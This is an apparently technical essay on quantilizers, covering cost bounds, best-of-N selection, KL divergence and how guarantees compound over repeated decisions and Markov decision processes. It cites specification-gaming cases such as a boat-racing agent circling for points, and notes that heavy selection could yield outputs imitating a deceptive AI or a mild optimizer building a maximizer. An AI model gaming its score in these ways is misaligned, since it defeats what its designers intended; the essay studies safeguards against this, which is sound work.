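# How mild optimization compounds over repeated decisions, selection rounds and search steps

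## What a quantilizer guarantees for a single choice

Mild optimization is a family of proposals in AI safety for agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. One such agent, the quantilizer, ranks its possible actions by some score and picks one at random from the top few percent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015 because she wanted an agent that could tolerate mistakes in its own goal. She developed it in a workshop paper the following year.

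Such mistakes are easy to make. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is stock market profit, and which would therefore be indifferent to causing a crash. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, lists several real, less dramatic cases. An agent that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race, and simulated creatures selected for speed grew large legs and fell over. In each case, the optimizer found behaviour outside the ordinary range where the designers' score tracked what they wanted.

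Searching harder can make this worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and noted that too much optimization against an imperfect one lowers true performance, an effect called over-optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on the tail of the error, which is the gap between the measure and the true goal. If that gap is occasionally enormous, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

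### The bound and its proof

Suppose that people, or a model that imitates people, would choose action a with probability D(a). This distribution is called the base policy, and the scheme depends on the designers trusting it. The agent ranks actions by a proxy score U(a), which is an imperfect measure of success. The hidden cost c(a) is the harm that the proxy score leaves out. Nobody knows c, but the theory needs to assume only that it is never negative and that its average under the base policy is small.

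A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by U, takes the best ones until their combined probability under D reaches q, and samples from that set in proportion to D. If the base policy consists of 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of the ten best plans with equal probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base policy could take.

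The cost bound takes two lines. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. An action inside the top set goes from D(a) to D(a)/q, an action that straddles the edge of the set gets no more than that, and every other action gets zero. So, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiply both sides by c(a), which is not negative, and add up over the actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

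The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times the base policy's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the base policy causes an accident once in 100,000 choices, the 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 and the 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 1,000. At q = 0.00001, the bound on the accident probability reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing.

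The second line does not contain U, so the bound holds however wrong the score is. A designer with the same information cannot get a higher expected score with the same guarantee. Suppose a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. For all the designer knows, the entire hidden cost falls on that action, in which case expected cost rises by more than a factor of 1/q. The designer therefore has to cap the ratio at 1/q for every action. Under that cap, the highest expected score comes from giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and the others none, which is quantilization. Carey points out that the more familiar compromise, maximizing a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human behaviour, has no such protection when there is a continuum of actions, because it settles on a single action that can be arbitrarily bad.

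This guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden cost is never negative. Suppose that nine actions in ten bring an unscored benefit of 1 and the tenth an unscored harm of 9, so the base policy breaks even on average. If the harmful action has the highest proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it and loses 9. Carey's version of the theorem allows for unscored benefits. If they can be as large as b, the guarantee worsens by b(1−q)/q, which is 9 in the example. If they have no upper limit, only plain imitation of the base policy still has a guarantee.

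Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores: a car that must climb out of a valley, a hopping robot, and a pinball game in which a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they beat agents trained to maximize the faulty score. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on pinball, the only task in which the theorem's assumption holds. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is somewhat overstated, since plain imitation was one of them.

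### Best-of-N and bits of selection

LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An exact quantilizer has to know where the top fraction begins. The practical approximation is best-of-N, which draws N samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With a language model as the base policy, this means generating N answers and returning the highest-scoring one.

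The cost bound also holds for best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer. It is F^N − G^N, where F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than that answer and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Because F and G are between 0 and 1, this difference is at most N(F − G). If no two answers tie, F − G is the answer's probability under the base policy, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under that policy.

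Unlike a 0.1-quantilizer, however, best-of-10 can return an answer from outside the top tenth. When answers are numerous and individually rare, this happens about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a fresh sample from the base policy with probability at most N/(N+1), or 91% for N = 10. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the probability is 95%. The quantilizer therefore scores higher under the same cap, as expected from the optimality argument.

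Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieves. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit. On this scale, a q-quantilizer exerts log2(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 bits for q = 0.01, and about 20 bits for one in a million. Each further bit doubles the number of samples needed, so Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing a language model can compete with training a bigger one.

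The same unit underlies an objection to quantilizers, that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a short output. If the base policy is random strings of instructions, in a language rich enough to express programs, an n-bit strategy turns up with probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q near 2^−n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits of output can match the quantilizer by specifying a pseudo-random list of strategies and the position of the first good one, which will probably be within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. The two agents are therefore equally capable, up to a constant number of bits. According to the objection, quantilizers add nothing, because safety researchers had already looked at restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

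The equivalence is sound, but the conclusion depends on the base policy. If the base policy is random motor commands, a robot twitches on the floor, and a quantilizer needs an astronomically small q to do anything useful. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time, a quantilizer that selects the top quarter of their attempts will do better than they do, with two bits of selection. Those two bits only choose among things a person might have done, even if one describes the quantilizer as a superintelligence with a two-bit output. Jermyn accepts this but draws a less optimistic conclusion. The agent is about as safe as the base policy as long as it is not much more capable, and the harder it selects, the further it moves from the behaviour that people trusted. A language model's base policy also covers more than good human conduct, so heavy selection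 may pick outputs that imitate a deceptive AI.

### Two measures of distance, and how they add up

The proof of the cost bound used one fact about the quantilizer, that it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The largest factor by which a new policy makes any action more likely is called the maximum probability ratio between the new policy and the base policy. The same proof shows that any policy with a maximum ratio of R has at most R times the base policy's expected hidden cost. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats the logarithm of this ratio as the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is one end of a range of measures.

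People who train language models usually track a different member of that range, the KL divergence. It is the average of the log ratio, ln(P(a)/D(a)), over actions drawn from the new policy P. Its unit here is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place.

Every action a quantilizer can take has the same ratio, leaving aside one at the edge, so the average log ratio (the KL divergence) equals the largest log ratio. Both are ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. The two measures differ for best-of-N. The maximum ratio can reach N, so its logarithm can reach 2.3 nats at N = 10, while Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, or 1.4 nats.

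In general, a policy can have a small KL divergence from the base policy but a huge maximum probability ratio. Suppose a policy takes one particular action with probability 1%, where the base policy would take it once in a billion choices, and otherwise behaves as the base policy does. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but its maximum ratio is ten million. If the hidden cost lies on that action, expected cost also rises by a factor of ten million. A small KL divergence alone therefore does not provide the quantilizer's guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, some policies under a KL penalty obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy.

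If the agent chooses twice, the probability of a pair of actions under either policy is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The ratio for the pair is therefore the product of the two ratios. If neither ratio can exceed R, the product cannot exceed R², and the bound over T choices is R^T.

KL divergences add instead, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives this chain rule for two choices. The divergence for the pair equals the divergence for the first choice plus the expected divergence for the second, given the first. The expectation is over first choices made by the new policy, not the base policy. For a language model, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the divergence for a whole text as the expected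 sum of the divergences at each token, the word or word fragment that the model produces at one step.

A small example shows both rules. The base policy tosses a fair coin twice, and heads scores higher than tails. The agent uses best-of-2 on the first toss, which raises the chance of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. If the first toss comes up heads, the agent uses best-of-2 again on the second. Otherwise, it follows the base policy on the second toss.

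| Outcome | Base policy | New policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 9/16 | 2.25 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 |

Each use of best-of-2 has a maximum ratio of 1.5 and a KL divergence of 0.131 nats. The second selection happens in only three runs out of four, so the KL divergence for the pair is 0.131 + (3/4 × 0.131) = 0.229 nats. The maximum ratio for the pair is still 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

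With stronger selection, the numbers grow quickly. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each of two independent choices has a maximum ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. After ten choices, the ratio is ten billion and the divergence is only 23 nats, because the divergence here is the logarithm of the ratio. The earlier example assumed that the base policy causes an accident in one of every 100,000 choices. If the rate is instead one in every 100,000 runs, five choices per run at q = 0.1 are enough for the bound to permit an accident in every run.

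MIRI already acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But R^T is an upper bound, and how close an agent comes to it depends on what it selects at each step and where the hidden cost lies. This leaves the question of how much of the single-choice guarantee remains when the agent chooses repeatedly.

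## Repeated decisions: selecting each action or selecting the whole plan

An agent that makes many choices in a row can quantilize in two ways. In per-step selection, it ranks its options at every step and samples from the best tenth. In whole-trajectory selection, it ranks complete plans and samples once from the best tenth. The two methods are the same when there is only one choice. Taylor compared them in a repeated game.

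The game is a series of independent rounds. In each round the agent picks an action and gets a score, and the total score is the sum. Two rounds are enough to show the problem. Suppose that in each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base policy picks numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

A per-step quantilizer always picks two numbers above 0.875. A whole-plan quantilizer picks from the best eighth of all pairs, which are the pairs that sum to at least 1.5, so it may well pick 0.95 and 0.6. The per-step quantilizer has a higher average score, 1.875, compared with 1.67 for the whole-plan quantilizer and 1 for the base policy. It also strays further from the base policy, which picks two numbers above 0.875 only once in 64 tries on average. If all the hidden cost lies on such pairs, the per-step quantilizer incurs 64 times the base policy's expected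 cost and the whole-plan quantilizer incurs 8 times.

### Three kinds of hidden cost

Whether the larger factor is a real danger depends on how harm comes about. Consider an assistant that answers unrelated customer e-mails, where a rude reply does the same damage whatever the other replies contained. The hidden cost of the whole run is then a sum with one term per round, c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T). The single-choice bound applies to each term, so the expected cost of round t is at most 1/q times the base policy's expected cost in that round. Adding up the rounds gives

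expected total cost ≤ (1/q) × the base policy's expected total cost.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. After a thousand e-mails, a 0.1-quantilizer has done at most ten times the harm that people would have done over as many e-mails.

Other harms depend on what the agent did before. For a software agent, deleting a folder is harmless while backups exist, but disastrous if the agent switched the backups off thirty steps earlier. The harm at step t then depends on all the actions up to t. Per-step selection can make that sequence of t actions up to (1/q)^t times as likely, so the bound on the harm at step t grows as q^−t. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step. With q = 0.1, the bound on that chance is one in 100,000 at the first step, one in 10,000 at the second and 1 at the sixth.

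Per-step selection does worst when harm depends on the whole combination of actions. Suppose a trading agent makes ten trades, and the market crashes only if all ten push the price down. The human base policy makes such a trade one time in ten, independently each time, so it causes a crash once in ten billion runs. If those trades have the highest proxy score, a per-step 0.1-quantilizer makes one every time and crashes the market in every run. Its expected harm is exactly q^−T times the base policy's, so no tighter general bound holds for per-step selection.

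A whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer crashes the market at most once in a billion runs. If each downward trade adds the same amount to the score, this agent makes an average of 2.8 downward trades per run, compared with one for the base policy.

| Hidden cost | Bound for per-step selection | Bound for whole-plan selection |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up over independent rounds | 1/q | 1/q |
| Depends on the actions so far | q^−t at step t | 1/q |
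| Depends on the whole combination | q^−T | 1/q |

Some cases fall between the table's rows. As long as the rounds are independent, the bound depends on how many actions a given harm involves. If it takes two particular actions out of a hundred to lose the data, the bound is q^−2, or 100 for a 0.1-quantilizer, however far apart the two actions are. If harm can arise in many ways but each involves at most k actions, the bound is q^−k. These bounds can fail once early actions change which situations the agent meets later, because selection at every earlier step can then make even a harm tied to one late action more likely.

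Assuming that costs add up across decisions gives the best bound and fits many ordinary tasks, but it can fail when the harm depends on the whole sequence of actions. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy is to decide by coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent whose trades spell out a malicious program is at most twice as likely as the coin to choose any given trade in a given minute. A designer who assumed additive costs would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is at most twice as costly as random trading.

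The example refutes the proof, but it is not evidence that per-step selection would cause the disaster, because nothing in the share price pushes a per-step quantilizer towards that particular sequence. Per-step selection may be safe in most settings, but showing this would require a condition on costs that rules out the malicious file without ruling out ordinary repeated work.

One candidate is to guard only against costs that a model can learn to compute. A second model would search for the cost function on which the agent's cost is highest relative to the base policy's, and the agent would be trained to keep that ratio low. In a variant, the second model bets on whether behaviour came from the agent or from the base policy. This would at least yield an algorithm to test. How well it works would depend heavily on how long a stretch of behaviour the second model sees, because a model that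 judges actions one at a time would miss that a hundred top-tenth actions in a row are unusual, even though each looks ordinary by itself.

### What a hundred rounds of selection buy

The two methods also differ greatly in how hard they optimize. Suppose the base policy's score in each of 100 independent rounds follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The top 10% of that distribution averages 1.755, so a per-step 0.1-quantilizer has an expected total score of 175.5.

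Under the base policy, the total over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of only 10, because good and bad rounds partly cancel. The top 10% of whole plans therefore averages 17.55. The per-step quantilizer averages ten times as much, which is 17.5 standard deviations above the base policy's mean. The base policy would do that well about three times in 10^69 runs.

This gap widens with the horizon because the total gain from per-step selection grows in proportion to T, while the total gain from whole-plan selection grows with the square root of T. Over 100 rounds, the whole-plan quantilizer gains 0.18 standard deviations per round, which lifts a typical action from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Over 10,000 rounds, it gains 0.018 standard deviations per round. At a fixed q and a long enough horizon, any single action by a whole-plan quantilizer is therefore hard to distinguish from an imitator's.

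If costs add up over rounds, the whole-plan quantilizer is more restrained than it needs to be. Both methods then guarantee a cost of at most ten times the base policy's, but the whole-plan quantilizer stays far below that limit. For example, the per-step quantilizer makes an action that scores three standard deviations above its round's average ten times as likely as the base policy does, while the whole-plan quantilizer makes it about 1.6 times as likely. A designer who knew that costs were additive should choose per-step selection, because the optimality argument for a single choice then applies to each round separately.

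When harm can depend on combinations of actions, the comparison reverses and favors selecting the whole plan. A whole-plan quantilizer could match the score of 175.5 by setting q near 10^−68, which gives a maximum probability ratio of about 10^68. The per-step quantilizer's ratio for the same score is far larger, at 10^100, though both ratios are too large to provide a useful guarantee.

The simplest remedy is to select less at each step. The factors for the steps multiply, so to keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, each step can have a factor of at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. Each step can then discard only the worst 2.3% of options.

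That restores the bound but greatly reduces the agent's average total. In the normal example, the total averages 5.5, less than a third of what whole-plan selection achieves with the same guarantee. The agent avoids the worst action in every round, but it cannot accept a poor round even when the others went well. With 1,000 rounds, it has to keep the best 99.77% of options each time, and its total averages 7.2, compared with 55.5 for whole-plan selection.

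A designer can also divide the factor unevenly, as long as the product stays at 10. If one decision in a hundred matters far more than the rest, it makes sense to apply the whole factor to that decision and imitate people in the others. With 100 equally important rounds, though, applying the whole factor to one round would yield only 1.755.

### Separate runs and many copies

Whole-plan selection gives a guarantee for one run. But most useful systems run many times, often with many copies running at once, and someone has to decide where one run ends and the next begins.

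If the harm in each run depends only on that run, expected harm adds up across runs. Suppose people cause an accident in one run out of 100,000. Over a million runs, they would cause 10 expected accidents, and a whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer would cause up to 100. That is still at most ten times the human rate, but a rate that sounded tolerable for one agent may not be tolerable for a million copies. Correlation between the copies doesn't change the expected number of accidents, but copies that share a flaw may have all their accidents on the same day.

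The bounds still multiply across runs when harm depends on several of them together. If a trading agent picks each day's plan from the best tenth of daily plans, an outcome within one day can be at most 10 times as likely as under the base policy. But a crash that requires the same kind of plan on thirty consecutive days can be up to 10^30 times as likely, because each day is now one step of a longer game. The same bound applies to thirty copies trading on one day. In general, K whole-plan quantilizers can make a joint outcome up to q^−K times as likely as K independent draws from the base policy would. Selecting each action separately over T steps per run would raise that bound to q^−KT, so selecting whole plans reduces the compounding but doesn't remove it.

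How bad this gets in practice depends partly on whether the people whose behavior the base policy imitates act independently. Traders, for example, panic together. If they would all sell at once on one day in a thousand, no agent can raise the probability of that event by more than a factor of a thousand, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Astronomically large increases are possible only for combinations of actions that independent people would almost never produce, so there is no record of what happens after them.

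A designer could treat all the runs as one plan and quantilize once. That keeps the factor at 1/q for any harm. But it also makes the agent as cautious as the square-root rule implies, and someone would have to rank joint plans covering every copy before the first copy started work.

### Sampling a whole plan one action at a time

Whole-plan selection is meant to keep an agent close to what people do, which is also the main complaint about it. Quantilization works well if the task needs only a plan at the 99th percentile and the disasters lie above the 99.99th. Stacking blocks might be such a task. Curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI is not, because the best of a hundred ordinary human plans would not succeed, and an agent that keeps to likely plans cannot carry out one unlikely enough to succeed.

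Chaining 100 actions that are each at the 99th percentile of what a person would do produces a far more extreme plan than one at the 99th percentile of whole plans. In the normal example, the chained actions total 233, more than 23 standard deviations above the average plan. A plan at the 99th percentile totals 23, and its typical action is only at the 59th percentile. An agent that chains actions this way soon ends up in situations that no person has ever brought about, and the quantilizer's guarantee no longer holds.

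An agent that moderates each action may still be better than a maximizer. Anyone who wants it to cure cancer wants it to leave the human distribution somehow, and it is reasonable to hope that moderation in each action would prevent some harms along the way. But no one has shown which harms it would prevent once the agent is far from human behaviour, and the market example shows one that it would not.

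There is a way to act step by step and keep the bound, which is to sample each action from the whole-plan quantilizer's own distribution, given the actions already taken. The rule at each step is

Q(next action | past) = D(next action | past) × h(past and next action) / h(past),

where h is the chance that the base policy, if it finished the plan from that point, would end up with a plan in the top fraction q. The agent favours actions that improve this chance and disfavours those that reduce it.

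For example, suppose we toss a fair coin three times, more heads is better, and q = 1/2. The top half then consists of the four sequences with at least two heads.

| Tosses so far | Chance that a fair coin finishes in the top half | Agent's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Heads | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1 |
| Heads, heads | 1 | 1/2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1 |

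Each of the four good sequences has probability 1/4, twice its probability under the fair coin. Once the agent has tossed two heads, its sequence is certain to be in the top half, so it goes back to tossing fairly. A per-step 0.5-quantilizer would choose heads all three times, making that sequence eight times as likely as under the fair coin.

The bound still holds because the ratios between Q and D multiply over a whole plan, and every h except the first and the last cancels. The first h is q, the base policy's chance of a top plan before anything has happened. The last h is 1 for a plan in the top fraction and 0 for any other. The product is therefore 1/q or 0, whatever the horizon. An agent that selects strongly at one step has less room to select later.

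When outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent has to rank policies, which are complete rules for responding to whatever happens, by their expected scores. If it ranked individual runs instead, the top tenth would include runs that scored well only because of luck, which the agent can't control. The agent can still fill in the policy as it goes, sampling responses only for the situations that arise.

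Conditional sampling also addresses the worry that a mild optimizer might build a maximizer and let it do the work. MIRI answered that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under its base policy. But writing such a program takes hundreds of small steps, and a human programmer might plausibly take any one of them. A per-step quantilizer could therefore build the maximizer without taking any step that looks bizarre. If the agent instead samples from the whole-plan distribution, it is at most 1/q times as likely to build the maximizer as it would be under the base policy.

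This helps only if the base policy makes such projects rare. A simple, broad distribution over programs may not distinguish plans that build optimizers from other plans, and the plans that build optimizers may score highest. If q is small enough, they could make up most of the top fraction.

### Why the exact version is hard to compute

h is hard to compute because, at every step, the agent needs to know how likely the base policy is to end up with a top plan after each possible action. Estimating this means predicting the rest of the run many times. If the chance is one in ten, estimating it to within about 10% of its true value takes about 900 simulated completions for each candidate action. The agent also needs to know the cutoff score for the top fraction.

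Small errors compound too. If an approximation makes the chosen action 5% more likely than it should be at every step, the error over 100 steps is a factor of 1.05^100, or about 130, which turns a nominal bound of 10 into about 1,300.

This is easy to avoid when selection is mild. The agent can draw complete plans from the base policy until one falls in the top fraction q, which takes ten draws on average at q = 0.1. It has to do this before acting, so it needs a simulator or a good model of how the world will respond. Stronger selection, at q = one in a million, takes a million draws on average, and a designer would then want the agent to search for good plans instead of drawing them at random.

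One shortcut is to break the distribution over plans into parts that the agent can handle separately. But exact factorizations are rare, and a plan built from individually likely parts may be very unlikely as a whole, which is the original problem again. Approximate factorizations are easier to find, and some may leave the effective q almost unchanged, but this is an unproven conjecture.

If the approximation turns out to matter, the agent can fall back on rejection sampling. It proposes plans from a convenient approximate distribution and accepts each with a probability proportional to its correct probability divided by its proposal probability, so the accepted plans follow the correct distribution exactly. The correct probability of any given plan is easy to calculate, since it is D/q for plans in the top fraction and zero for the rest. The approximate distribution only has to produce good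 plans more often than the base policy does.

In the normal example, the agent can draw proposals from 100 independent rounds whose average scores are all raised slightly, just enough that the expected total equals the threshold for the top fraction q. It then needs 4.4 proposals per accepted plan instead of 10 when q is 0.1, and about 12 instead of a million when q is one in a million.

These figures are optimistic, because the scores in the example are independent and the designer knows their distribution. The proposals must also cover every plan in the top fraction, since rejection sampling cannot recover plans that are never proposed. A per-step 0.1-quantilizer would be useless as a source of proposals here. It produces only plans whose actions are all in the top tenth, while nearly every plan in the whole-plan quantilizer's top fraction has many actions outside the top tenth.

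### Whole plans in practice

Even an exact sampler needs a base policy whose complete plans do little hidden harm on average, and this is harder to establish for longer plans. To be 95% confident that people cause an accident in fewer than one run in 100,000, a designer would need to watch about 300,000 runs without an accident. The designer would also have to let any accidents happen while observing the base policy.

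Longer plans also have more remote consequences. In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that for a fully general, autonomous task, the unscored effects of an action could be enormously good or bad, so only imitation has a guarantee. He thinks quantilization could suit narrower tasks under several conditions. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and the score and demonstrations together must capture everything important. The agent must not make rare but hugely beneficial outcomes less frequent, and the score must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions and calls for experiments.

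In his own experiments, Carey selected whole trajectories. To apply a theory of single choices to tasks with many steps, he treated an entire policy as one action. He ranked each recorded demonstration by its proxy score over the whole episode, kept the top fraction, q, and trained a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. He had 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the hopping robot and 380 for pinball, so the strictest setting, q = 0.01, left about nine, 38 and four. Selecting whole runs leaves little data for training, which may partly explain the weak results on the car and pinball tasks.

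The filter satisfies the 1/q bound for the recorded runs, but the trained agent may not. The network learns which action to take in the current situation, so it can combine the start of one demonstration with the end of another and produce a run that no demonstrator made. Carey acknowledges that the network only approximates a quantilizer and may fall short of the guarantee.

The departure is larger on the hopping robot. The demonstrators could push each joint forwards, push it backwards or leave it alone, but the trained agent applied the average of these actions, weighted by the probabilities the network predicted. If the network gave a forward push a 70% chance and a backward push a 30% chance, the robot pushed the joint forwards at 40% strength, which no demonstrator could have done. Carey's theorem gives no protection to a policy that takes actions outside the demonstrations, yet quantilization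 had its best result on this task.

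## Quantilization in a Markov decision process

In most work, an agent's early actions change the situations it meets later, so independent rounds are a poor model. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state brings a reward, and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor λ of 0.9, for example, each step's reward has 90% of the weight of the previous step's.

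Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) gives an algorithm for quantilizing in a Markov decision process. In her version, the hidden cost depends on the states an agent visits, and the guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer.

### The worst penalty an adversary can choose

The construction is a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then attaches a hidden penalty c(s) to each state s. Penalties cannot be negative, and their average under the base policy can be at most 1. The agent tries to maximize its reward minus the worst penalty the adversary could choose.

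Let D(s) be the share of its discounted time that the base policy spends in state s, and Q(s) the agent's share. Let U(s) be the reward, which plays the part of the proxy score. The agent then maximizes

Σ Q(s)U(s) − η × (the largest possible Σ Q(s)c(s)),

where η sets how much the penalty counts. To find the worst case, let R be the largest value of Q(s)/D(s) over all states. Since Q(s) is at most R × D(s) everywhere,

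Σ Q(s)c(s) ≤ R Σ D(s)c(s) ≤ R.

The adversary can reach this limit by putting a penalty of 1/D(s) on the state with the highest ratio and none elsewhere. The average penalty is then 1 for the base policy and R for the agent. So the agent's objective is its average reward minus ηR, which no longer involves the adversary. If the agent visits a state that the base policy never visits, the adversary can put an unlimited penalty there without using any of its budget. The best policy therefore never visits such states.

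The proof is the same as for the single-choice bound, except that time spent in states replaces the probability of actions. If the agent could jump to any state, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But it can only reach states through the available actions, so in general no simple "top fraction" describes its behavior.

A natural choice for η is the average amount by which the reward overstates the true value under the base policy, counting states where it doesn't overstate as zero. The result of the game is then a guaranteed minimum for the agent's true value. This choice of η also removes the problem with unscored benefits. In the earlier example, one action in ten brought an unscored harm of 9, so η is 0.9, and a ratio of 10 allows for the full loss of 9 that the 0.1-quantilizer suffered. However, the designer must know η or an upper limit for it.

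A designer can also fix a cap on R and maximize reward under it, which is nearly the same problem. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in a risky state. With a cap of 10, the agent spends at most 10% of its time there, whether the run lasts ten steps or a million. The ratios for whole sequences still multiply, but no penalty in this game depends on a whole sequence, so the bound has no exponential factor. For independent rounds with additive penalties, the cap gives the same 1/q bound as before.

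The agent can always copy the base policy, which has R = 1, so its guaranteed result is at least the base policy's average reward minus η, however long the horizon. If the base policy's choices depend only on the current state, the guaranteed result also converges as λ approaches 1.

### A trading example with three states

Suppose a trading agent can have no position, a small position or a large position, and starts with none. At each step it either adds to its position, which moves it up one size, or closes it, which takes it back to none. Adding to a large position keeps it large. The reward per step is 0 with no position, 1 with a small one and 2 with a large one, and λ is 0.9. Human traders, who supply the base policy, add one time in ten.

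The first step has 10% of the total weight, and all of it goes to "no position". The humans return to that state on 90% of the remaining steps, so they spend 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of their discounted time there. They hold a small position for 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.91 = 8.19% of the time, which leaves 0.81% for a large one.

A per-step 0.1-quantilizer always adds, because adding is the better action in every state and makes up exactly the top tenth. It spends 81% of its time in a large position, which is 100 times the human share because each of the two steps up multiplies the share by 10. With k sizes of position, the share for the largest would be 10^k times the human share.

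A cap of 10 on the ratio for each state lets the agent hold a large position at most 8.1% of the time. It uses all of that time, since a large position gives the highest reward. It should also open a position whenever it has none, which makes its time in a small position 0.9 times its time with no position. The remaining 91.9% therefore splits into 48.4% with no position and 43.5% with a small one.

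| Policy | None | Small | Large | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | 91% | 8.19% | 0.81% | 0.098 |
| Per-step 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 9% | 81% | 1.71 |
| Cap of 10 on each state's ratio | 48.4% | 43.5% | 8.1% | 0.597 |

The capped agent earns six times what the humans earn and about a third of what the per-step quantilizer earns. It can reach these shares by adding to a small position 21% of the time and closing every large position after one step.

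If η is fixed instead of the cap, the agent chooses its own ratio. At η = 0.05, meaning that profits overstate the true value by an average of 0.05 per step under human trading, it stops at a ratio of 5.5. Each further unit would add at most 0.012 to the reward but subtract 0.05 from the guaranteed result. The guaranteed result at 5.5 is 0.27 per step, compared with 0.05 for imitating the humans and −3.3 for always adding.

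### What the best policy looks like and how to compute it

The agent can ignore its history and choose based only on the current state and the step number, which is called a Markov policy. We can turn any policy that uses the history into a Markov policy by averaging its choices, for each state and step number, over all the histories that lead there. The averaged policy visits every state exactly as often at every step as the original, so it has the same reward and the same worst penalty. If the discount is geometric, as in the example, the same averaging works across steps, so the agent can also ignore the step number. A policy that depends only on the current state is called stationary.

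An ordinary maximizer in a known process never needs to randomize, but a quantilizer generally does. In the trading example, the best deterministic policy under the cap opens small positions and always closes them. It earns 0.474, compared with 0.597 for the agent that sometimes opens large positions.

Kosoy finds the exact policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed result and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state (six shares in the trading example). The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must match the time flowing into it from the start and from other states. States that the base policy never visits get no time. For every state s, the guaranteed result can be at most the average reward minus η × Q(s)/D(s). The program maximizes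 the guaranteed result. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state then gives the probability of choosing that action.

The computing time is polynomial in the size of the input, so quantilizing in a known finite process is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. This is a large improvement on whole-plan selection, where the agent had to estimate at every step its chance of ending up with a top plan. But the improvement comes from assuming that harm is a sum over states.

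### Harm that the states do not record

The trading agent can also spend 8.1% of its time in a large position by adding to a small position only 2.1% of the time and then holding the large one indefinitely. The linear program does not rank the version that closes after one step above this one, because both have the same rewards and worst penalties.

Suppose, however, that the market crashes only when someone has held a large position for five steps in a row. The agent that closes at once never causes a crash. The agent that holds spends 5.3% of its discounted time in the dangerous condition, compared with about one part in two million for human traders, which is an increase by a factor of about 100,000. The exponential factor returns because the danger depends on five steps and each state describes only one.

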